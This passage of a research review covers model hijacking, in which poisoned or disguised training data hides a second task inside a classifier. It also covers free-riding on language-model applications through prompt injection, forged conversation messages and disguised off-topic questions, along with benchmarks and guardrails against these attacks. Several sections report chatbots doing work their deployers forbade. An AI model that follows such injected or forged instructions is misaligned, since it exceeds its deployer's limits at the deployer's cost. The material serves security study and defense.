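| Topic of news articles | 4 | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 2 | 82.3% | 92.0% |

The translator still translated about as well as before. Its BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely translations match a reference, was 28.2 after the film-review hijacking, compared with 28.5 for a clean model. A single translator could also handle the film, tweet and news tasks at once, with almost no loss. Hijacked summarizers also did well, correctly classifying 89.7% of the film-review sentences and 92.7% of full-length reviews. A model that freely continues a text reached only 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Si and colleagues thought that such a model has too much freedom in what it writes to use the listed words reliably.

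Ditto needs a much smaller share of the training data than Chameleon. The film-review task used 63,450 planted pairs alongside 4.5 million genuine ones, or about 1.4%. The paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.0139%. With a tenth as many planted pairs, accuracy fell to 52.9%, barely better than chance.

The planted texts are not well concealed. At the settings used for the film reviews, the program changed about 55% of the words in the planted translations. When the researchers limited it to a single pass, it changed 25%, but accuracy on the hidden task fell back to 53%. The changes can damage the grammar. In one English summary, "his future wife, who becomes his slave" became "his then wife, whom becomes an slave". Anyone who read a few dozen of the planted texts would probably become suspicious. Si and colleagues argued that owners of large web collections are used to such errors,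 which may be true when the collection is automatic.

### More classes, and text inside pictures

Chameleon and Ditto work through the training data alone. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the limit on the number of classes by assuming a more powerful attacker, who trains the whole model. The attacker could be a contractor hired to train it, or someone who uploads a finished model to a marketplace like Hugging Face for others to download and deploy. The deployed model must also return its raw score for every label, not just the winning label.

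During training, the attacker adds a layer to the end of the model that converts scores for the official task into scores for the hidden task. For example, the layer can convert a digit recognizer's ten scores into scores for 43 kinds of traffic sign. Ten scores are enough because the layer uses the whole pattern of scores, not only the highest one. The attacker keeps the layer private and delivers the rest of the model, which behaves like an ordinary digit recognizer.

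To handle mismatched data, the attacker also optimizes a single noise pattern and adds it to every picture from the hidden task, much as in adversarial reprogramming. Training alternates between the official task and the hidden one so that neither dominates. The attacker doesn't need to disguise the pictures, because the owner never sees them.

He and colleagues reported two ratios. The camouflage ratio, the hijacked model's accuracy on the official task divided by a clean model's, stayed at about 98% or higher. The exploitability ratio, the hijacked model's accuracy on the hidden task divided by that of a model trained openly for that task, exceeded 85% for most pairs of tasks and 60% in the hardest cases, such as classifying 43 traffic signs with a hijacked digit recognizer.

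The researchers also compared CAMH with their own reconstruction of the Chameleon attacks, with recognizing photographed house numbers as the task hidden in a handwritten-digit model. The reconstructed attacks had exploitability ratios below 10%, while CAMH reached 94.7%. Most of the difference seems to come from the attacker's control over training, since CAMH still reached 92.2% without both the noise and the extra layer. The two tasks have the same number of classes, so the extra layer was of little use here.

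In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) returned to the weaker attacker, who can only add training data, and hid a text task inside an image classifier. Their network, the Blender, uses the language model BERT to turn a sentence into numbers, then blends these into a photograph or a picture of digits. Like the Camouflager, it balances keeping the picture close to the original image with keeping its content close to the sentence. For instance, a five-star restaurant review became a picture of digits with the label "4".

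The attackers used 5,000 blended pictures for each classifier. They hid two tasks, sorting Chinese news articles into five topics and guessing the number of stars in Yelp reviews. Across the three classifiers they attacked, accuracy was 94 to 95% on the news task and 65 to 68% on the review task, within four points of a text classifier trained on the full data. The classifiers lost less than 2% of their accuracy on their official tasks. The blended pictures made up about 8% of the training pictures for the largest of the three datasets and half for the smallest.

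Zhang and colleagues also addressed the mismatch between pictures and labels. They trained their own classifier, collected the photographs it misclassified most confidently, and picked out by hand the ones a person would struggle to label. A wrong label on such a picture is much less conspicuous. The hijacked classifier still needs at least as many labels as the hidden task.

### Hijacking without access to training

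Ghorbel and colleagues argued that an attacker may not need to alter the training data. Their attack, SnatchML, identified people by comparing the output scores of emotion-recognition networks. Unlike Chameleon, it can handle more classes than the official task has, because comparing patterns of scores does not require one official label per class.

Ghorbel and colleagues also tried it on unrelated tasks. They matched the scores of a network trained on ImageNet photographs against reference examples, and the network classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy but CIFAR-100 pictures with only 20%. Networks trained to classify heart rhythms recognized spoken digits 23 to 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

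The victim's training helps the attack, but part of the accuracy in these figures comes from having good reference examples. In another test, the researchers used a small untrained network with random weights. By comparing its internal values, they read 80% of the digits correctly and identified 67% of the people in a set of face photographs, versus 65% from the ImageNet network's internal values. Similar pictures still produce similar internal values in a network with random weights, and comparing a new digit with labeled examples is an old way to read digits that needs no network. When the researchers could see only the untrained network's output scores, as an outside attacker would, its accuracy on the digits dropped to 30%.

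Federated learning proved a hard setting for poisoning, although Salem and colleagues had used it as their concrete example. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, found that existing attacks reached only about 10% accuracy on handwritten digits, no better than guessing. A malicious participant contributes to only a few rounds of training, and the honest participants' updates wash out the effect. Li and colleagues' own attack, which is closer to reprogramming than to poisoning, reached 92.75% without tampering with the model. As a participant, the attacker receives a copy of the shared model and uses it to prepare a noise pattern for each digit. These patterns also work on the final model.

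### Defenses and their cost to the owner

Most of the defenses that researchers have tested either leave the hidden task working or damage the official one.

| Defense | Attack | Effect on the hidden task | Effect on the official task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw each picture before classifying it | Chameleon, digits in CIFAR-10 | Success falls to 11.1% | Accuracy falls by 37.2 points |
| Redraw each picture before classifying it | Adverse Chameleon, faces in CIFAR-10 | Success falls to 18.4% | Accuracy falls by 41.6 points |
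| Redraw each picture before classifying it | CAMH, house numbers in a traffic-sign model | Accuracy falls from 91.8% to 69.8% | Accuracy falls from 90.8% to 35.7% |
| Smooth each picture with a median filter | CAMH, same models | Accuracy falls from 91.8% to 90.1% | Accuracy falls from 90.8% to 88.8% |
| Discard training pictures far from the center of their class | Vera Verto | Success falls almost to guessing | Accuracy falls by about 15 points on average |
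| Flag texts with words that disturb their fluency | Ditto | Catches 77.2% of planted texts | Flags 51.1% of genuine texts |
| Train the model to unlearn the hidden task | SnatchML, people in an emotion model | Accuracy rises from 29% to 33% | Accuracy falls from 94% to 67% |
| Shrink the model to a tenth of its width | SnatchML, type of pneumonia in an X-ray model | Accuracy falls from 76.4% to 54.1% | Accuracy falls from 85.3% to 85.1% |

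In the first three rows, an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, does the redrawing. This removes faint details that both Chameleon and the official classifier depend on. Against CAMH, the autoencoder harmed the owner more than the attacker.

Salem and colleagues also considered rejecting pictures about which the model is unusually certain or uncertain, but the disguised pictures and the ordinary ones overlapped too much for this to work without rejecting many genuine queries. The class-center method, which did stop Vera Verto, requires data that the owner knows to be clean. Zhang and colleagues tried EPIC, which drops isolated examples during training. It lowered the attack's success rate but left the attack effective in most cases.

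ONION, the text defense in the table, uses a language model to measure how much each word disrupts a sentence's fluency. At a stricter setting, it flagged 97.1% of the planted translations but also 94.8% of the genuine ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

Shrinking the model is the only defense in the table with almost no downside for the owner, but it did not work consistently. Shrinking a different network slightly improved the attacker's result on the pneumonia task. Shrinking also did little against an attacker who could see the network's internal values and still reached 75.6% accuracy on the shrunken model.

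Owners have easier defenses, based on what each attack needs. CAMH and SnatchML depend on the full list of scores, so a service can withhold it by returning only the top label. Ghorbel and colleagues found that SnatchML's accuracy rose with the number of scores available and leveled off at around 100 out of 1,000. Returning only the top label would not stop Chameleon or Vera Verto, which need nothing more. Against those attacks, the owner has to control who supplies the training data and how much. Chameleon needed at least several thousand pictures, which is a lot to accept from an unknown source.

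### Who would go to the trouble

Three of the hijacking papers estimate how much money the attacker saves. One, by Zhang and colleagues, cited Google's price for renting a V100, a graphics chip for machine learning, at $0.992 to $2.48 an hour. At those rates, an attacker who would otherwise rent a V100 continuously could save about $720 to $1,800 a month. Another, by Salem and colleagues, quoted $0.11 to $2.44 an hour for hosting a model in Europe.

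Few hidden tasks of this kind would keep such a chip busy. Even at 100 pictures a second, a modest rate for a small classifier, an hour at $2.48 would cover 360,000 pictures, so each stolen answer would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent. Si and colleagues found a higher price for text, $5 per 1,000 records, or half a cent each. General language models have since undercut that price. At Claude Haiku 4.5's current prices, classifying a 100-token review with a five-token answer costs about a hundredth of a cent, and the buyer doesn't need to train anything.

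Preparing the attack takes more work. The attacker needs thousands of labeled examples of the hidden task, has to disguise them and get them into the training data, and then wait for the owner to release the model. Someone with that many labeled examples can usually train a classifier openly. In each of Si and colleagues' comparisons for translation, the openly trained model was also more accurate.

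The queries may not save the attacker any computing either. A Chameleon attacker has to run the Camouflager for each picture. A Vera Verto attacker has to prepare pictures for a classifier with about 12 million weights by running BERT, which has about 110 million in its standard form. The attacker first trains BERT on the hidden task and then removes its last layer. Before the removal, BERT could already do the hidden task. A CAMH attacker has trained the victim's model and can keep a copy, and a participant in federated learning receives one. Of the poisoning attacks, only Ditto's queries take the attacker almost no computing, since the attacker only sends a text and counts words.

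Getting enough poison into the data is another obstacle. According to *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), real attackers typically control less than 0.1% of an open data source, while conventional backdoors need 5 to 10%. Ditto failed even at 0.14%. A company that supplies much of an owner's data could add far more poison, but it would be easy to identify afterward.

Getting the model's owner blamed is a more plausible motive for an attacker than saving money, and it does not require much accuracy. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a single successful example might be enough to hold an owner responsible. But a hijacked classifier returns a harmless label such as "horse", which becomes illicit only when the attacker's software and conversion table translate it. An accuser would have to explain how they got both. The experiments measured accuracy, so they could not test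 whether a court or regulator would blame the owner.

Ghorbel and colleagues described a case in which the model's owner is at fault. A company could buy an emotion-recognition model from a reputable vendor, use it to track individuals, and point to the vendor's paperwork if anyone asked. The company would not need to poison the training data or use unusual inputs, and it could see the model's internal values, which give better results than the output scores. They argued that this kind of misuse undermines rules such as the European Union's AI Act, insofar as these judge a model's risk by the task it was trained for.

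None of these hijacking papers reports a case outside the laboratory. The nearest real-world evidence concerns the marketplaces where a CAMH attacker might distribute a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites researchers who monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. Those models contained code that could break into a user's computer when someone loaded them. Scans for such code would not reveal a hidden task, because a hijacked model can be a file that contains only weights.

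## Language-model applications that do far more than intended

Someone who wants a customer-service chatbot to write a program can start by asking it, because the chatbot runs on a general language model that its provider has already trained to write code, translate and summarize. The deployer has only added a system prompt and perhaps some documents about the business. The attacker's preparation therefore takes a few minutes of typing, whereas reprogramming an image classifier took millions of preparatory runs and hijacking one took thousands of disguised training examples.

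Ordinary software can do only what its programmers wrote. A ticket-booking page has no function for sorting a list, so no input will make it sort one. According to *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), language models have changed the developer's role from building an application's abilities to restricting them. An application therefore keeps any ability that its deployer forgets to restrict. The paper reproduces a system prompt that only describes a travel guide that gives tourists practical, customized plans in a warm tone. Nothing in the prompt rules out writing a sorting program. Even a restriction written into the prompt works only as well as the model follows it.

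### A car dealer's chatbot, December 2023

Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at electric cars on Chevrolet of Watsonville's website when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he wanted to see how general the chatbot was, so he asked it for a Python script, and it wrote one. VentureBeat reported that he had asked for a script to solve the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

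White posted screenshots, and other people began testing the chatbot. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to accept an offer of $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe with a list price of $58,195. Bakke gained nothing, since the reply did not bind the dealer, but White got programming work that the dealer or its software supplier paid for.

The chatbot came from Fullpath, which supplied chatbots to several hundred dealers. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, received an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and his team shut down the chatbot on that site. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and wrote that 99% had failed, which leaves about 30 successes. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused. In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More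 Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath claimed to have thwarted all of the more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat. That can be true only of attempts to get at the dealer's data, because White did get his script. Fullpath also added software that automatically bans users who make such attempts.

Most of these people were joking, but at least one suggested free-riding. According to The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support*, a Threads user presented the chatbot as a way to avoid paying $20 a month for a ChatGPT Plus subscription. Fullpath described its product as a limited version of GPT-4, so the chatbot was worth less than the subscription.

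Nobody published what the weekend's usage cost. If each of the 3,000 attempts had used as many tokens as an average support conversation, together they would cost between $11 and $56 at Claude Haiku 4.5's current prices. The strong models of 2023 cost much more, but the publicity and the loss of the chatbot probably mattered more to Fullpath than the cost of the tokens.

### Thirty-six commercial applications

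Six months earlier, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) had tested commercial products more systematically in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. They first tried known prompt-injection tricks on ten applications, including writing assistants and business-analysis tools. The tricks clearly worked only on two chatbots, which the researchers discounted because chatbots are supposed to answer users' questions. Some of the other applications treated user input as material to analyze, not as instructions to follow. Others accepted or displayed only text in a certain format, or worked in several steps with time limits that cut off long replies.

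The researchers then built an automated tool, HouYi, which uses a second language model to infer an application's purpose from its normal replies. HouYi then writes inputs meant to make the application's underlying model treat the attacker's text as a new question, checks the replies, and revises inputs that fail.

HouYi succeeded against 31 of 36 applications. The researchers gave it five goals, including drafting spam, revealing the system prompt and writing a standard sorting program. Of the 31 vulnerable applications, 29 produced the sorting program in all five attempts. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, a note-taking service with more than 20 million users. The total of 31 somewhat overstates the problem because it includes the two chatbots that the researchers had discounted in the first round and some products intended to write code.

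Liu and colleagues treated unrestricted use of the model as a separate outcome from the theft of a system prompt, and called it prompt abuse. Their example was Parea, a free application that rephrased users' questions to get better answers from ChatGPT. They estimated that abuse could cost its developers $259.20 a day:

90,000 tokens per minute × 1,440 minutes × $0.002 per 1,000 tokens = $259.20

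This figure is a maximum, not a measured loss. It assumes that free-riders continuously use about 130 million tokens a day, as much as 35,000 average support conversations, and that Parea does nothing to stop them. The paper also warns of losses in the millions of dollars across the industry. If all 31 vulnerable applications lost money at Parea's maximum rate, the total would be about $2.9 million a year. Free-riders would gain that much only if they had a use for all of that text from GPT-3.5, which was already OpenAI's cheaper model.

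Five applications withstood HouYi. As with those that had resisted the simpler tricks, their design limited them more than their instructions did. Three used models specialized for a single job, such as writing stories, so they had little general ability for an attacker to divert. Another parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output before showing it to the user. The fifth combined a language model with a speech model, and the researchers thought it might still yield to a more careful attack.

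### The capability space

*Beyond Jailbreak*, which its researchers presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, puts the problem in general terms. A language model *M* can do a very large range of tasks. A developer chooses a set of them, *T*, and adds constraints, *C*, such as the system prompt. The tasks that remain available are the application's capability space. In a simplified form of the paper's notation, the application should satisfy two conditions:

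Pr(*M* completes *t* | *C*) > 0 for every task *t* in *T*

Pr(*M* completes *t* | *C*) = 0 for every task *t* outside *T*

Pr is the probability that the model completes the task under the constraints. The first condition means that the application can do its job, and the second means that no input can make it do anything else.

The second condition is an ideal. A language model's output is partly random, so a tester who sees a hundred refusals can conclude only that other responses are unlikely. An outsider also has to guess what belongs in *T*, because developers rarely publish a complete list of what their application is for.

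Zhang and colleagues distinguish three failures. In a capability downgrade, an input makes the application do its job badly. In their example, a cryptocurrency company uses a language model to check its operators' transactions, and an operator words a fraudulent transaction so that the model approves it. In a capability upgrade, the application does work outside its intended tasks while the base model's safety rules still hold, as when the operator uses the same checking system for unrelated work. In a capability jailbreak, both the developer's limits and the safety rules fail, and the application will carry out any task, including harmful ones.

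Of the three, only an upgrade amounts to parasitic computation, because it gives the attacker ordinary useful work that the deployer pays for. A downgrade gives the attacker a wrong answer to the application's own question, which may be valuable to a fraudster but is not computation they could use elsewhere. A jailbreak is mainly a way to get forbidden content.

An upgrade is also harder for the provider to prevent. A request for a sorting program is misuse only because the user sent it to an application meant for something else. The provider's safety training does not cover such a request, so the deployer's constraints have to stop it.

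### What the applications did

The researchers' testing framework, LLMApp-Eval, starts with a survey of four marketplaces for applications built on language models: OpenAI's GPT Store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Poe, an independent platform that offers models from many companies. The team gathered descriptions of 807,207 applications, more than 70% of them from the GPT Store, and used a classifier to sort them into 20 categories such as law, shopping and weather. Volunteers who checked a sample of 200 agreed with 96% of the labels.

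The team then chose the 50 most popular applications on each platform. One was no longer available, which left 199. For each category, they collected questions that its applications suggest to users, and added tasks that GPT-4o wrote to fall outside an application's stated abilities. They put these questions to applications from other categories. They also asked ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year. GPT-4o judged whether each reply completed the task, and volunteers agreed with 283 of 300 judgments.

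An application counted as open to capability upgrade if it did tasks from at least 15 categories. The team set the threshold this high because neighboring categories overlap, and an education application may reasonably answer a question about books.

| Platform | Applications tested | Answered general-knowledge questions | Did tasks from 15 or more categories | Completed a harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
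| GPT Store | 50 | 50 | 49 | 46 |
| Coze | 50 | 46 | 35 | 47 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 42 | 33 | 47 |
| Poe | 50 | 34 | 27 | 38 |
| Total | 199 | 172 | 144 | 178 |

The 144 applications (72%) in the fourth column are the result relevant to free-riding. The paper's text swaps the figures for AgentBuilder and Poe, which doesn't change the total. The paper's more prominent figure, 178 applications (89%), counts those that completed at least one harmful task. All but 17 did so only after the researchers jailbroke them.

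The researchers did not need such techniques to get unrelated work out of the applications. In most cases they simply asked.

### Which limits held

AgentBuilder publishes some of its applications' system prompts, and the team scored 11,176 of them. For one score, a language model counted the constraints in each prompt, meaning sentences that described something the application should not do, and rated how firm each one was from 1 to 5. It found no constraints in 43% of the prompts.

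The share of prompts that don't restrict unrelated work is probably higher still. The only constraint the paper counts in its example prompt for a cruise-ticket assistant is an instruction to tell customers when tickets have sold out. That instruction would not discourage anyone from asking the assistant for computer code.

The prompts of most of the 199 popular applications are secret, so the team could not compare each application's prompt with its behavior. Instead, they ran a controlled experiment in which they built two applications on each platform, one from a prompt without restrictions and one from the same prompt with explicit limits added. The limits reduced the number of unrelated task types that the applications would do by between 5.3% and 80%. The largest reduction was on AgentBuilder, from 15 of 21 types to 3.

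The wide range shows that a good prompt alone is not enough. The same limits were much less effective on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model available through Poe, than on Baidu's Wenxin. The experiment used only one original prompt, though the team repeated it five times.

An application's tools can also let it do more than intended. OpenAI equips new applications in the GPT Store with web search and image generation by default, so applications built for other purposes could draw pictures and report the weather. On Coze and AgentBuilder, no application outside the image category could do image tasks. But AgentBuilder had other unnecessary defaults. The team found 258 applications there with a map tool, and judged that 117 of them, including a divorce adviser, had no use for it.

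The 27 applications that failed the general-knowledge questions rarely did any other unrelated task, for three reasons, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some checked whether a question was on topic. Others followed a fixed sequence, like an intelligence test that went through its ten questions whatever the user typed. A third group accepted or produced only certain kinds of data, like an image generator that answered every message with a picture. The fixed sequences and formats resemble traditional software, and Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that formatting rules and multi-step designs blocked simple attacks. Topic checks were less dependable. The language model itself usually performs them, and some applications with such checks still did unrelated work.

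### From willingness to free-riding

If an application does an unrelated task when asked, a free-rider could use it. This test does not show whether anyone is doing so, or how much it would cost the owner.

The test tasks, such as asking a travel application about the seasons, were too small to save anyone money, and the researchers deliberately sent few of them to avoid disturbing the services. A free-rider with real work to do has to send long texts, make many requests and get answers in a form that other software can use. The researchers did not measure how much text each application would accept, how soon the platform would cut off a heavy user, or how the answers compared with those of a model that anyone can use directly.

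The harm also depends on who pays for the model. The GPT Store had the highest rate of capability upgrade, at 49 of 50 applications, but upgrades matter least there because its applications run inside ChatGPT. A user who gets a recipe application to write code could have asked ChatGPT for the same code, and OpenAI would have borne the cost either way, so the application's developer loses nothing. Free-riding does more damage when a business pays for a chatbot that is open to the public, as the Chevrolet dealer did.

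Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no internal company applications, but argue that anything built in the same way would face similar risks. The evidence on public business chatbots suggests a smaller risk. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins, ready-made components that small businesses use to add a chatbot to a website, which were in use on more than 10,000 websites. The researchers recovered the system prompts of 219 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin, and 97% of the prompts included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's scope. Few owners had thought of this instruction themselves, since about three quarters of the prompts were close copies of templates, mostly the plugin maker's own, and all of the maker's templates included it.

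Kaya and colleagues then simulated a shop that sells water bottles and tried to get its sales chatbot to write a short Python program. They tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran each combination ten times. The attacker either sent an ordinary message or exploited a flaw in the plugin. Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, relied on the visitor's browser to send back a record of the conversation and did not check it, so an attacker could insert messages that seemed to come from the chatbot or its owner.

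| System prompt | Ordinary user message | Forged chatbot message | Forged owner's instruction (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales role, no strict limits | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Also forbids unrelated tasks | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Also forbids coding by name | 0% | 15% | 24% |

The figures are the share of trials in which the chatbot wrote the program. The paper's text gives a success rate of about 20% for ordinary messages against the loosest prompt, but its detailed results show 11 successes in 110 trials (10%), ten of them with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

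The zeros are more impressive because the attacker's ordinary messages included an instruction to take on a new role. But they cover only one kind of request and one phrasing, since the team was measuring the effect of the plugins' flaws and did not try to find the strongest attack. For a business whose prompt forbids unrelated tasks, the plugin was the bigger weakness, because someone who could forge the conversation got past the same prompt in more than a third of trials.

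This helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. The marketplace applications often had no limits, and most of their developers were not paying for other people's use. The website chatbots had limits because a plugin maker had put them in its templates. Applying the 72% figure to every chatbot on the web would greatly overestimate free-riding.

There is some evidence that people were already abusing these applications. Zhang and colleagues cite the Chinese social network RedNote, which hurriedly added a translation feature in early 2025 as American TikTok users arrived. Users found that it would follow instructions instead of translating them. The paper doesn't include figures for how many people did this or what it cost. In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues reported their findings to the maker of the most popular plugin. By December, the maker had fixed the flaw and replaced its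 templates with stricter ones that forbid coding. The researchers thought the ban on coding was probably a response to abuse that users had reported.

Website owners' bills might also show signs of free-riding, but nobody seems to have studied them. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 of the websites in September 2024, 13 chatbots had stopped working because the owner's OpenAI allowance had run out. Either free-riders or ordinary visitors could have used up the allowances. The researchers thought that many owners lacked the skill or resources to maintain a chatbot.

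Software that people have written to divert models is better evidence of diversion. Hou and colleagues found hundreds of projects that repackage free access to language models. Most use general chat services such as DeepSeek's and Google's, which are more useful to a free-rider than a shop's chatbot and have fewer limits on subject matter. The project that used Chipotle's support chatbot for coding is an exception, because that chatbot had a much narrower purpose.

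## Keeping a language model to its assigned purpose

A deployer who writes clear limits into a system prompt still depends on the model to follow them. LLMApp-Eval provided little evidence about this because most of the prompts were secret. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) wrote their own strict prompts and tested how well 26 language models followed them. They define operational safety as a model's ability to answer requests that fit its assigned purpose and refuse the rest. Answering suitable requests matters because a chatbot that refuses everything is useless to the deployer, even though it never strays from its purpose.

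### How the test works

The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants. BankHelper, for example, answers general banking questions and explains how to activate a card, and MediScheduler books medical appointments. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, gives rules for resisting prompt injection, and includes a standard reply to out-of-scope requests and some sample answers.

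For each assistant, GPT-5 wrote 50 questions that fit the assistant's purpose. Three people checked them and replaced any that did not fit. The openly unrelated questions were the same for every assistant. They were 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from anatomy to world religions.

The researchers then had a Llama model rewrite every unrelated question to look like part of each assistant's job. In one example, a school exercise on fractions became a request for MediScheduler to classify a transaction for a compliance audit, though the right answer was still the fraction. A second model compared the rewritten questions with the originals and judged that 98.6% still asked the same thing.

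The score combines accepting and refusing:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

*A* is the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts. *R* is the average of its refusal rates for openly unrelated questions and for disguised ones. The largest Qwen-3 model, from Alibaba, accepted 99.1% of in-scope questions and refused 99.3% of openly unrelated questions and 28.7% of disguised ones. *R* is therefore 64.0, and the score is 2 × 99.1 × 64.0 / 163.1 = 77.8. An ordinary average of *A* and *R* would be about 81.5. The formula gives a result closer to the lower number, and a model that accepted or refused everything would score zero.

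### What the models did

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Openly unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B (Mistral AI) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
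| Qwen-3 235B (Alibaba) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 15B (Microsoft) | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% | 70.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B (Google) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (Meta) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

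These figures are for English. The researchers also tested the open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Chinese and Hindi, and disguised questions usually got past them in those languages too. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Models with nearly equal scores can suit different deployers. Mistral 24B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both score about 80, but Mistral refused 27% of legitimate questions and Flash-Lite only 3%. A shop would probably prefer Flash-Lite and accept some unauthorized use. The score also weights disguised and openly unrelated questions equally, although a public chatbot may receive few disguised ones.

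A high score doesn't guarantee much against a determined attacker. Lei and colleagues used a further disguise, which they did not publish, to get Claude Opus 4.1 to write sample code in three programming languages while acting as MediScheduler. GPT-5 also answered a coding question.

Disguised questions, however, get less accurate answers. Five models that answered 81 to 85% of the original exam questions correctly got only 67 to 71% right after the questions had been rewritten for BankHelper. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the rewriting, and it could answer 83.5% of the originals correctly by itself. A free-rider with short questions would therefore do better to ask Llama directly. Disguise could still be worthwhile for a long job, such as writing a program, if a single cover story is enough for all of it.

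Getting a model to answer one off-topic question can make it easier to get answers to others. In a test with a human-resources assistant, the researchers first asked a disguised question that the model was likely to answer, then continued the conversation. Phi-4's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 67% to 8%, and Mistral's from 93% to 29%. A deployer could therefore benefit from starting a new conversation whenever one goes off topic.

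Longer prompts helped Llama-3.3 refuse openly unrelated questions. It refused 18% of them with only the first of the prompt's eight parts, 85% with the first six, and 71% with all eight. It refused no more than 5% of disguised questions at any prompt length.

### Reminding the model after the question

Lei and colleagues suspected that a disguised question makes a model less likely to follow its system prompt because the question comes just before the answer. They tried adding a short instruction after the user's message. In the first version, Q-ground, the model restates the question in its simplest form, which strips away the cover story, and then decides whether to answer. In the second, P-ground, the model sets the message aside and returns to the system prompt before deciding.

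Each cell below gives the score, followed by the share of legitimate questions refused.

| Model | System prompt only | Restate the question | Go back to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 54 (0%) | 77 (9%) | 95 (2%) |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65 (15%) | 83 (11%) | 92 (14%) |
| Mistral 24B | 80 (27%) | 85 (24%) | 89 (20%) |
| Phi-4 15B | 70 (5%) | 89 (9%) | 87 (16%) |
| GPT-5 | 89 (1%) | 92 (2%) | 92 (2%) |
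| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 (3%) | 84 (18%) | 71 (43%) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 64 (26%) | 58 (7%) | 51 (63%) |

The extra text adds only a few dozen tokens per message, so it costs the deployer little. But an instruction that works well on one model can make another refuse legitimate users. The instruction raised Llama's score by 41 points with almost no harm to customers, while Flash-Lite, given the same instruction, refused 43% of the people it was supposed to help. A deployer has to test the instruction on its own model, and again whenever the provider replaces that model.

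### Filtering requests and answers

A deployer can also have separate software decide which requests to allow. A topic classifier reads each request before the main model does and blocks those that don't fit the assistant's purpose. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs in production. The classifier is a language model with about 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token, which keeps it fast. It compares each request with a written list of permitted kinds of request, which a second language model drafts by reading the assistant's code and tools. The filter first runs on real traffic without blocking anything, so that staff can add legitimate requests that the draft missed.

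It was tested on 2,180 labeled messages for four imaginary assistants that handled office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. The hardest cases were requests that would be normal for one assistant but were sent to another.

| What the filter has to go on | Unrelated messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% | about 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 83.3% | about 3.7% |
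| The same list, revised after studying its mistakes | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests only | 14.5% | not stated |

The list of forbidden requests did badly because nobody can list everything an assistant is not for. Using it alongside the list of permitted requests more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked, to 8.2%, and lowered overall accuracy. The figures probably overstate the filter's performance somewhat, because the researchers labeled the test messages using the same list of permitted requests that the filter applies.

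Uber's filter takes a median of 95 milliseconds per check. Uber runs it on its own machines because Pal and colleagues could not reliably get below 100 milliseconds with OpenAI or Anthropic models called over the internet. A small shop that rents its filter would have a longer wait and pay for a second model call with every message.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained a much smaller classifier for Singapore's government technology agency on pairs of system prompts and requests generated by GPT-4o. Each check took about 0.03 seconds on an old graphics chip. The classifier caught 99% of unrelated requests in artificial test data, compared with 42% for a simpler method that only measured how similar the request was to the system prompt. On a public set of jailbreak attempts, each paired with a randomly chosen system prompt,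 the classifier caught 68%.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing each request with an application's past traffic and flagging requests that differ greatly from the usual ones. It is a position paper and includes no measurements.

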